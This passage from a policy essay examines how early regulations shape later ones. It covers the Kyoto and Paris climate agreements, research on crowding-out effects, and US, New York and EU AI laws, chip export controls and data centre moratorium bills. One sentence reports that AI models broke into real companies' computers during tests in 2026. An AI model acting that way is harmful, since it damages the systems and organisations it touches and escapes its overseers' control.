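Critics cite Kyoto as a case of lock-in because governments found this division hard to change. Before negotiators had finished, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that bound the United States but not developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol. China became the largest emitter in about 2006 and still had no target. Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, and Japan and Russia refused targets for a second period, from 2013 to 2020. The amendment that created the second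 period needed ratification by three-quarters of the members and came into force on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

A delay like that would make a compute threshold ineffective. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a threshold that takes eight years to change ends up about 6,600 times too loose, compared with only about 1.7 times for one that officials can change in six months.

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments gave up both Kyoto's fixed division between developed and developing countries and its negotiated targets. Each country writes its own pledge and is supposed to submit a more ambitious one every five years, but there is no penalty for missing a pledge. Negotiators had learned from Kyoto's failures what the United States and China would refuse, and the 1992 climate convention gave them a forum to try again. But Paris came eighteen years after Kyoto, and in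 that time the world's annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than 40 per cent.

The Kyoto Protocol influenced European law more than it influenced the next climate treaty. *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) describes the protocol as essential to the creation of the European Union's emissions trading system, which began in 2005. The system caps emissions from power stations and factories and lets firms trade permits. Power companies at first received most of their permits free, but governments later made them buy permits at auction. The EU also lowered the cap by 1.74 per cent a year at first, and has lowered it by more than 4 per cent a year since 2024. A treaty that is a poor model for later treaties can still have value as a precedent if some of its members write it into their own laws.

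### When early measures lower the barriers to stricter ones

The European system is one example in the same researchers' theory of policy sequencing, published in its final form as *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (2018). Economists usually recommend a carbon price as the cheapest way to cut emissions. Pahle and colleagues argue that governments often cannot adopt a high carbon price straight away, but that a less efficient policy may remove the barriers to one. They describe four such barriers, with examples mostly from Germany and California.

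| Barrier | How an earlier measure lowered it |
|---|---|
| Cost | German solar power needed support of about €500 per megawatt-hour in 2000. Subsidies created a protected market in which producers learned to make it far more cheaply. |
| Opposing interests | California's policies built up a renewable energy industry, which helped to defeat a 2010 ballot measure that would in effect have repealed the state's climate rules. |
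| Weak institutions | California gave climate policy to its Air Resources Board, which had regulated air pollution for decades and had expert staff. |
| Free riding, when other places do nothing | California linked its carbon market with Quebec's, and other American states may adopt its stricter car standards. |

California and Germany then raised their targets. At the start of the 2000s, each aimed to get 20 per cent of its electricity from renewable sources by 2020. By the mid-2010s, California was aiming for 50 per cent by 2030 and Germany for at least 80 per cent by 2050.

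To prove a case of sequencing, a researcher has to show that a barrier existed, that the earlier policy lowered it, and that a stricter policy followed as a result. Pahle and colleagues concede that this is very hard to do rigorously. They also chose Germany and California because both were leaders in climate policy, so the comparison cannot show how often the same approach fails elsewhere.

They also warn of "bad lock-in". The renewable energy firms that German subsidies created have opposed replacing those subsidies with a stricter carbon price, which would threaten their business. An early measure creates supporters who may not back the later measures its designers hoped for. The subsidies also became expensive. When the surcharge on electricity bills jumped by almost half in 2013, public criticism pushed the government towards auctions, which made the support cheaper. By 2016 more than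 2,100 companies, using about a quarter of Germany's electricity, were at least partly exempt from the surcharge. The exemptions weakened industry's resistance and probably helped the policy survive.

Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing*, looked for the same pattern in the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters. They sorted climate policies into eight types, such as subsidies, regulations and research funding, and recorded when each country first used each type in six parts of the economy. Countries that adopted a national carbon price did so after almost every other type, on average 5 to 18 years after they began with other policies. Countries with more policies already in place also tended to set a higher price.

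This evidence is broader than two success stories, but it has gaps. The study left out Finland, Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Poland, which adopted carbon taxes around 1990, because the records of their other policies were incomplete. These countries are the most likely to break the pattern. The order of events is also ambiguous, as Linsenmeier and colleagues acknowledge, because a government that already plans a carbon price may pass other measures to prepare for it. The sequences also come only from countries that eventually adopted a price. By the end of 2020 about 40 countries had one and about 150 did not, so many governments had passed early measures without yet taking the later step.

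Early measures can also be reversed before they have built enough support. The Roosevelt Institute (2025) notes that American policy has swung between carbon pricing and green industrial policy. Congress passed large clean energy subsidies in 2022, in part because carbon taxes had failed politically, and cut many of them back in 2025. In 2023, Germany passed a law to phase out the fossil-fuel heating used in three-quarters of its homes. Opposition parties campaigned to repeal it, and the government that took office in 2025 has begun to weaken it. Two decades of successful earlier steps did not protect a measure that directly affected people's homes. A chip regime that started with data centres and later expanded to laptops could meet the same resistance.

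For AI chips, free riding is the hardest of the four barriers to overcome. A national chip register would train inspectors and might make tracking cheaper, but it would not stop another country from training dangerous models. Export controls may even make free riding harder to prevent by spurring the growth of China's own chip industry.

### Does a mild measure weaken support for a strict one?

A first measure may also weaken support for stronger action by persuading people that somebody has dealt with the problem, an effect researchers call crowding out. The most direct tests are six experiments published in 2019, mostly with American volunteers recruited online. Participants imagined they were policymakers. Some could only accept or reject a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Others could also adopt a mild measure, or "nudge", with or without the tax. The nudge would enrol households in a green electricity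 plan unless they opted out.

In some later experiments the researchers asked about the two policies one after the other and varied the order.

| Experiment | People compared | Support for the tax alone, or asked first | Support with the nudge on offer, or asked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Repeat, stressing the tax's costs | 399 | 46% | 38% |
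| Costs stressed, green energy nudge | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Costs stressed, pension nudge | 400 | 44% | 44% |
| Order varied | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| Order varied, alumni of a public policy school | 321 | 76% | 59% |
| Order varied, final experiment | 379 | 70% | 60% |

The nudge reduced support for the tax in every comparison except the one where the nudge concerned pensions, which suggests that people were treating the nudge as a substitute for the tax. Three of the differences were not statistically significant on their own. The pooled environmental experiments showed an effect of 0.30 standard deviations, or about 15 percentage points on a question that splits people evenly. The alumni result is the most relevant to legislation, because more than half of those surveyed had worked on public policy.

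Asking about the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge. The nudge's effect on support for the tax was easy to remove. In the final experiment, 60 per cent supported the tax after considering the nudge. Support was 72 per cent when the researchers had explained that the nudge would achieve little, and 73 per cent when they pointed out that the revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes.

*Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017), by the political scientist Seth Werfel, tested whether a sense of progress has the same effect. The study involved more than 14,000 people in Japan, some of whom were randomly chosen to complete a checklist of the ways they had saved energy at home after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Those who completed it were less willing to support a higher tax on carbon emissions than those who had not seen it, and the drop was larger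 among those who had done more to save energy.

Later tests produced different results. In *Costly Distractions*, by Hagmann, Liao and colleagues, people who had read about measures aimed at individuals suggested more such measures themselves and rated taxes and mandates as less effective. Landcare Research, a New Zealand institute, reports that among 1,846 surveyed owners of small rural properties, those who first read about the importance of individual action were less supportive of climate policy for farming.

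By contrast, *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025) found no change in support for government policies after showing people in Iran and Australia different mixtures of those policies and lifestyle changes. Its two experiments were based on the design of *Costly Distractions*. The first had about 300 people in each country, divided into three groups, and by a rough calculation each country's sample had only a slightly better than even chance of detecting an effect of 0.30. The second, with about 620 Australians, had a chance of around 86 per cent, so its result is stronger evidence. Neither experiment offered people a choice between a mild policy and a strict one, so they do not directly test the 2019 finding.

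Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, told Americans about a possible technical fix, reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, and then asked them about a national carbon tax. Ghasemi and colleagues list this among the studies that found no crowding out. They also describe an experiment in which recalling past green behaviour reduced support for a carbon tax, but increased it when participants thought about how that behaviour fitted their values.

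Reviews that pool many studies find little effect in either direction. Maki, Carrico and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover*, estimated that encouraging one green behaviour lowers support for policy by 0.01 standard deviations, or about half a percentage point. A larger review, *More green than gray?* by Geiger, Brick and colleagues (2021), covered 26,613 people and found almost no effect on other green behaviour, but it did not measure support for policy. Both these results and those of the 2019 experiments can be right, because most of the research in the reviews is about what people do at home, while the experiments are about what people want governments to do.

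The legal scholar Sunstein (2023), a leading advocate of nudges, goes further and writes that there is "no empirical support" for the idea that measures aimed at individuals make systemic reform less likely. Several experiments do find that such measures reduce public support for systemic reform, so his claim is too strong about public opinion, though it is easier to defend about actual reform. The experiments measure what people say within minutes of hearing about a policy that does not yet exist, so they leave out what a real law does over the following years, such as building an agency or changing what companies want. They can show that a mild measure may tempt people to stop there, but not how often legislatures actually stop.

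### What helped governments go further

The historical cases involve real laws over decades, but there are few of them, and people choose them already knowing how they ended. At the 1992 Rio summit, where countries signed the climate convention, governments also adopted non-binding Forest Principles, which many hoped would lead to a forest treaty. There is still no such treaty, and hardly anyone cites the principles as a precedent. The United States loosened its limits on computer exports over a decade, and several arms-control treaties lapsed. A sponsor of a first AI law therefore cannot use the famous cases to estimate how often such laws succeed. The cases are more useful as a guide to designing the law.

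The procedure for changing a rule seems to matter a great deal. Ozone negotiators could tighten a cut in months, while climate negotiators needed a new round of ratification. A chip law could give an agency similar power to change thresholds. But officials can also use such power to loosen limits, as the Commerce Department did in January 2026 when it opened the way for faster chips to go to China. Legislators could let the agency tighten a limit on its own but require a vote to loosen it, though chip companies would surely resist.

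Countries outside an agreement also need a reason to join. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out and gave money to those that joined, whereas a country could ignore Kyoto without penalty. The MIRI draft would cut non-members off from AI chips, and Plan A would offer them data centres and a share of the wealth. American export controls impose a penalty but offer no reward. China cannot gain access to the best chips by accepting inspections, so the controls give it no reason to move towards a joint regime.

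Strengthening the first measures also depended on someone noticing that they were inadequate. Ozone scientists measured the damage directly and reported on a schedule, but it took a war to reveal that nuclear inspections had failed. A first chip law would be a more useful precedent if it paid people to look for its failures, for example by hiding test shipments from the regulator or publishing an annual estimate of smuggling.

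Finally, the ozone negotiators treated their early agreements as unfinished. The Montreal Protocol required a scientific review in 1990, before most of its cuts were due. The experiments support this approach, since people who heard that a nudge would do little still backed the tax. Raimi (2021) reviews the research in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* and similarly advises campaigners to present small actions as steps towards a larger goal. However, Volokh's work on slippery slopes suggests that presenting a chip register this way would also alert opponents.

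## What AI laws and bills have done for the measures that followed

Four early AI measures have already been followed by later ones. California's governor vetoed a strict bill, and two states then passed milder laws. The European Union adopted its AI Act and later postponed part of it. The United States applied export controls to chips and then to finished AI models. A bill to halt data centre construction came six months before a bill to ban superintelligence. The evidence that the earlier measure caused the later one ranges from strong to very thin.

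### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, a 2024 bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, covered AI models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties.

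The hardware section of *SB 1047* required the operator of a computing cluster to identify any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model, and to assess whether the customer intended to train one. It also required operators to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's work promptly. Plan A would make similar but much stricter demands of data centres.

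Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) notes that the state is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), quotes his objection that rules for only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. But Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and he appointed a working group, which reported in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, adopted some of the group's recommendations, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

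The table compares the two bills with the final version of New York's RAISE Act.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a cost above $100 million | 10<sup>26</sup> operations; main duties only for firms with revenue above $500 million | Same as SB 53 |
| Safety plan | Required before training | Firms publish one of their own design | Same as SB 53 |
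| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly independent audits | Yes | No | No |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No |
| Checks on cluster customers | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the model's computing cost, then 30 per cent | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

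SB 53 kept SB 1047's disclosure requirements, including whistleblower protection, and dropped the provisions that could have stopped a company from training or releasing a model. Its penalties are also much lower. For a model that used $500 million of computing, a first violation that caused harm could have brought a penalty of up to $50 million under SB 1047, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

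SB 53 dropped the hardware section of SB 1047. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists the checks on cloud customers among the parts of SB 1047 that drew criticism, along with the shutdown rule and new liability for harms. As it moved through the legislature, SB 53 also lost a requirement for audits from 2030 and the attorney general's power to update its definitions. By then Anthropic supported the bill, and the state Senate had passed it by 37 votes to none.

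The evidence that SB 1047 led to SB 53 is strong. The same senator wrote both bills, the working group existed because of the veto, and the committee's analysis lists SB 1047 as one of SB 53's inspirations. An article in Lawfare concludes that the earlier failure shaped the later success. SB 1047 very probably made a Californian law more likely, but it did much less for hardware regulation. Others can still copy its section on computing clusters, but neither California nor New York has used it, and sponsors may mainly learn from it that such checks lose votes.

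Newsom's stated objection does not explain the changes well, because SB 53 also covers only the largest models, and its main duties apply only to the largest companies. He signed it anyway, which suggests that the burden on developers mattered more to him than the scope.

The threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations has outlasted the measures that first contained it. It appeared in Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, then in SB 1047, and is now law in two states. Tested definitions are supposed to carry over in this way, but the number has become dated since 2023. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations in October 2023 would take about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> by January 2027, when California's technology department must make its first recommendation on whether to change the definition. The legislature would still have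 to vote on any change.

### How California's law weakened New York's

SB 1047 also inspired the RAISE Act, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The version New York's legislators passed in 2025 was stricter than SB 53. It prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

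Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the original article with a new one. The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the new definition of a frontier model matches California's almost word for word. The amendments also removed the ban on release and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level.

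California's SB 53 was at least part of the reason for the changes to New York's RAISE Act. Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the bill's whole text with California's law or else veto the bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She could make that threat only because California had already enacted its law. But she was under other pressures too. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes partly to the technology industry. About a week before Hochul signed, President Trump had issued Executive Order 14365, which raised the prospect of lawsuits against states with, in the order's words, "the most onerous and excessive" AI laws, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

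Whether California's example helped depends on what Hochul would have done without it. Suppose, for illustration, that the stricter New York law was worth 100 and the final one is worth 40. If California's example made her certain to sign the final law, it helped only if the chance that she would otherwise have signed the stricter one was below 40 per cent. She reportedly threatened a veto, which suggests that the chance was low, though she may have been bargaining.

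Unlike California, New York also created an office, within its Department of Financial Services, that can make rules and will charge large developers a fee to cover its costs. To develop or run a frontier model in the state, these developers must file a statement of who owns them and renew it at least every two years. If a later legislature wants stricter reporting, it will already have an office to enforce it, and the office could add some reporting duties on its own.

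### The fight over federal preemption

State laws gave their opponents a reason to seek a federal law that would override them, which lawyers call preemption. In mid-2025 the Senate removed a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) reported. Republicans were trying again by November, according to Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. In 2026 their proposals began to offer more in return:

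- In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. It would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. One safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
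- In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. It would set national standards for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
- In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, while overriding state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

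The July bill would require the independent audits that California had dropped, and the September draft would go further than SB 1047 by letting the government stop a release. So a weak state law came before stronger federal proposals. State laws probably made federal lawmakers more interested in a single national standard, since the FRONTIER Act's sponsors say they want to avoid a patchwork of state rules. It is less clear that state laws made the federal proposals stricter, because AI models also became much more capable during 2026 and the federal government intervened against two of them in June.

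Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December. If it eventually overrides the state laws with something weaker, SB 53 will have led to less regulation. Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democratic control of both chambers from January could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. President Trump could still veto such a standard.

### The European Union's postponed AI Act

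The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a compute threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations but also lets regulators consider other evidence, such as test results or the number of business users. A panel of scientists can alert them to dangerous models below the threshold. California's working group recommended this kind of flexibility, and the committee's analysis of SB 53 names the AI Act as another of the bill's inspirations. California borrowed the general approach but not the flexibility, which would help the law keep up with better algorithms. SB 53 has only a fixed compute threshold and yearly recommendations to the legislature.

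The European Commission proposed revising the EU's AI Act in November 2025, before all of it applied. According to The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, many believed the Trump administration had pressed for the change, and campaign groups feared losing protections they had worked hard to win.

The resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties on high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earliest of these duties had been due on 2 August 2026, less than a week after the amendment came into force. The amendment also banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. That ban began to apply on 2 December.

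The AI Act made a ban on nudification apps quicker to pass, though it did not cause the public anger about them. The Act already contained a list of forbidden practices, and legislators could add to it through a bill that was already under consideration for other reasons. The ease of amending the Act also helped the companies that wanted a delay, since a law that is easy to amend helps whoever has more influence at the time.

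The Regulatory Review's article argues that governments have more than one chance to regulate AI and should expect to revise their rules as they learn. The Omnibus supports the first claim, because it went from proposal to law in only about eight months. It is weaker evidence that governments revise rules because they have learned something, since there was political pressure behind this revision.

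Sponsors of hardware regulation can also learn less from the postponement than it seems, because it delayed rules for particular uses of AI. The duties on general-purpose models, including models above the compute threshold, had applied since August 2025.

### Export controls, from chips to models

In January 2026, the US Commerce Department began considering sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, subject to conditions. Astral Codex Ten describes these conditions as "a substantial fraction of the way to Plan A's" chip rules. Scott Alexander lists both sets of rules, so readers can check this claim.

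| Plan A's requirement | Closest condition in the January 2026 rule |
|---|---|
| Chip factories register and accept inspections | An outside laboratory tests the chips' performance |
| Buyers register, and need permission to resell | Chipmakers identify their customers, and show that those customers identify theirs |
| Data centres register, accept inspections and resist cyberattacks | Chipmakers certify the physical security of the sites |
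| Data centres publish the size of their training runs and can prove what code they run | Customers promise not to disclose the weights (trained parameters) of models trained on the chips without telling the US government |
| Either government can halt the chips | None |

The conditions resemble Plan A in their rules on buyers and, fairly closely, in their rules on security. The resemblance is weak for the requirements that would let a rival check what a data centre is doing, which a treaty would need most. The conditions also apply to a limited set of sales, while Plan A would cover nearly all AI chips.

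Alexander recalls that the January rule drew little protest. If so, a likely reason is that it gave chipmakers access to the Chinese market along with the new checks. Volokh recommends this kind of bundle for calming fears of a slippery slope. But the checks apply only while there are sales, and Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China in November.

Later that month the department restricted rented computing. The rule depends on exporters knowing whom a data centre serves, and the January checks may have made it seem more workable. But the smuggling accusations against Megaspeed are at least as good an explanation for the rule.

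Regulation moved from chips to models in June 2026. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework in which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), in Lawfare, describes these events and calls the result a licensing system in practice. According to Astral Codex Ten, officials feared that people would use one of the models, Claude Fable, for hacking and terrorism, and allowed it back only after Anthropic promised more safeguards.

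Existing export controls made the later measure possible. The department already had the legal power, the staff and a practice of issuing orders to technology companies, so it could remove a model from the market without waiting for Congress. This supports the claim that an agency built for one purpose can serve another in an emergency. It does not show that AI safety laws lead to stronger ones, because export controls were never an AI safety law. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would also have controlled the export of some model weights, and officials may have drawn on it, but the administration was still refusing in November to release information about its testing framework.

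That secrecy limits what later lawmakers can learn. They know that the government can force a company to withdraw a model for 19 days, but not what standard the models failed or how officials decided that the new safeguards were enough. The September Senate draft, which includes a power to block unsafe models, might supply a public standard. It came three months after the withdrawals and may have been a response to them.

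### The data centre moratorium

On 25 March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and the Democratic representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop the building of AI data centres, the most direct attempt at hardware regulation in these four sequences. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would also halt upgrades to existing sites, though data centres already running could continue.

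The bill would cover any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define. It would also cover sites above 20 megawatts with either very high-power server racks or liquid cooling. Twenty megawatts can power at most about 16,000 H100s. Satellites can find sites of that size fairly reliably, so the ban would be much easier to police than the MIRI draft's limit of 16 chips.

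The moratorium would last until Congress enacted one or more laws that did all of the following:

- require the federal government to review and approve AI products before release;
- prevent job losses from AI and share AI companies' wealth with the public;
- ensure that new data centres do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, have the consent of local communities, receive no subsidies and create union jobs;
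- expressly end the moratorium.

Science and Power's *Writers Keep Trashing Sanders’s Data Center Bill*, which defends the bill, claims that any one of eight kinds of law would be enough to end the moratorium. The bill's text does not support this. A single law could end the moratorium, but only by meeting every condition. Even so, the conditions could not bind a later Congress, which could repeal the moratorium with an ordinary law whenever it had the votes.

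The conditions would still matter politically, because they would give AI companies a strong reason to help pass some kind of AI law. The companies can now keep building if Congress does nothing, but under the moratorium they would need Congress to act.

The bill would also ban exports of AI hardware to any country without comparable laws, including re-exports and transfers within such a country. The ban would cover chips, computers, networking equipment and storage for use in AI data centres or large-scale AI work. Few if any countries now have all the laws the bill would require, so the ban would at first apply to almost the whole world, including allies. As under the Montreal Protocol's trade rules, other countries could regain access by adopting similar rules. But this bill would require laws on wages, subsidies and electricity prices as well as AI safety, whereas the Montreal Protocol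 required controls on a short list of chemicals.

A moratorium would not stop research. On the estimates used earlier for compute overhang, better algorithms account for about 44 per cent of progress, so freezing the number of chips for a year would delay progress by about seven months at most. Building data centres abroad would shorten the delay. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* points to Singapore, which paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022 while companies kept building elsewhere in the region. The export ban is meant to prevent this, but it could also speed up the growth of foreign chip industries, as earlier controls may have done in China.

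### Breaking the seal or inviting a backlash

The bill has almost no chance of becoming law, so it matters mostly for its effect, good or bad, on other measures. Supporters think it would make later federal AI laws easier to pass. Science and Power reads it as a demand for almost any regulation from a Congress that has passed very little. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says the bill would give democracy time to catch up. It also notes that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both said they would support slowing down if others did too. A reader of Asterisk added that the bill might bring people who worry about jobs or electricity bills into a coalition with people who worry about AI itself.

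Some of the bill's critics also fear advanced AI. A policy advocate writing in Asterisk calls it a progressive "policy grab bag" and warns that it could make AI safety a left-wing issue when it needs support from both parties. Others add that much of the opposition to data centres rests on exaggerated claims about water and energy. If the public associates AI safety with those claims, opponents can dismiss later, better-designed limits on compute as disguised environmentalism. The advocate concedes that the bill might instead prompt members of both parties to write more careful ones.

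Local moratoria give some support to both sides. More than 100 communities had already stopped or paused data centre construction when Sanders announced his bill for a national pause, and 12 states were considering statewide bans. The bill therefore followed a movement that had already made pausing construction a normal subject of politics. But most of these local decisions were not about dangerous AI. Denver's moratorium, which Sanders cited in support of his bill, responded to worries about land and electricity, according to Asterisk. Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* reports that Prince George's County, Maryland, stopped issuing permits after a petition gathered more than 20,000 signatures.

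The bill's sponsorship suggests that it started with narrow support. Its text names only Sanders, and Ocasio-Cortez had not introduced a companion bill in the House when Science and Power's article appeared. Democratic senators John Fetterman and Mark Warner attacked the idea at once, with Fetterman calling it "China First" and Warner calling it "idiocy". The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, had sponsors from both parties from the beginning.

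A backlash could weaken support for AI safety rules, which polling has found in both parties. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of American adults, including 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans, wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. The survey predates the bill, so it doesn't measure the bill's effect, and it had no question about stopping construction. If the critics are right, Republican support for AI safety rules should fall in later surveys as the issue becomes more closely tied to Sanders.

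There has been little sign of that backlash since March. Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft in June and introduced a bill with mandatory audits in July. But this is also poor evidence that Sanders made later AI rules easier to propose, because Congress was already moving towards a federal law. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had proposed compulsory federal testing of advanced models in September 2025, and the White House published a framework for AI legislation the week before Sanders's announcement. Obernolte's proposals look more like part of that earlier effort than a response to the moratorium.

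### From data centres to superintelligence

In September 2026 Sanders and the Democratic representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to a later article in Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Critics in the article argue that the bill's definitions would make some of today's AI illegal. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI systems that build better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

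This bill answers a main complaint about the moratorium, because it regulates the technology that Sanders says he fears. He may have learned from the criticism. He may also have reacted to events that summer, when AI models broke into real companies' computers during tests and the government had already made one developer withdraw its models. The moratorium very probably helped make him the best-known advocate of a pause in Congress, but the evidence does not show that it brought him new allies. Both lead sponsors of the new bill are still from the same side of politics.

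Casar's narrower ban would be hard to enforce without some way to see what data centres are computing. The moratorium bill makes a modest start on this. It would require the Secretary of Energy to publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre, including its energy use and finances, and would allow subpoenas and inspections to check them. Science and Power suggests that Congress could pass this part without the moratorium. These reporting and inspection rules would create a national list of large sites and a staff with the right to enter them, though they would not count chips or reveal training runs.
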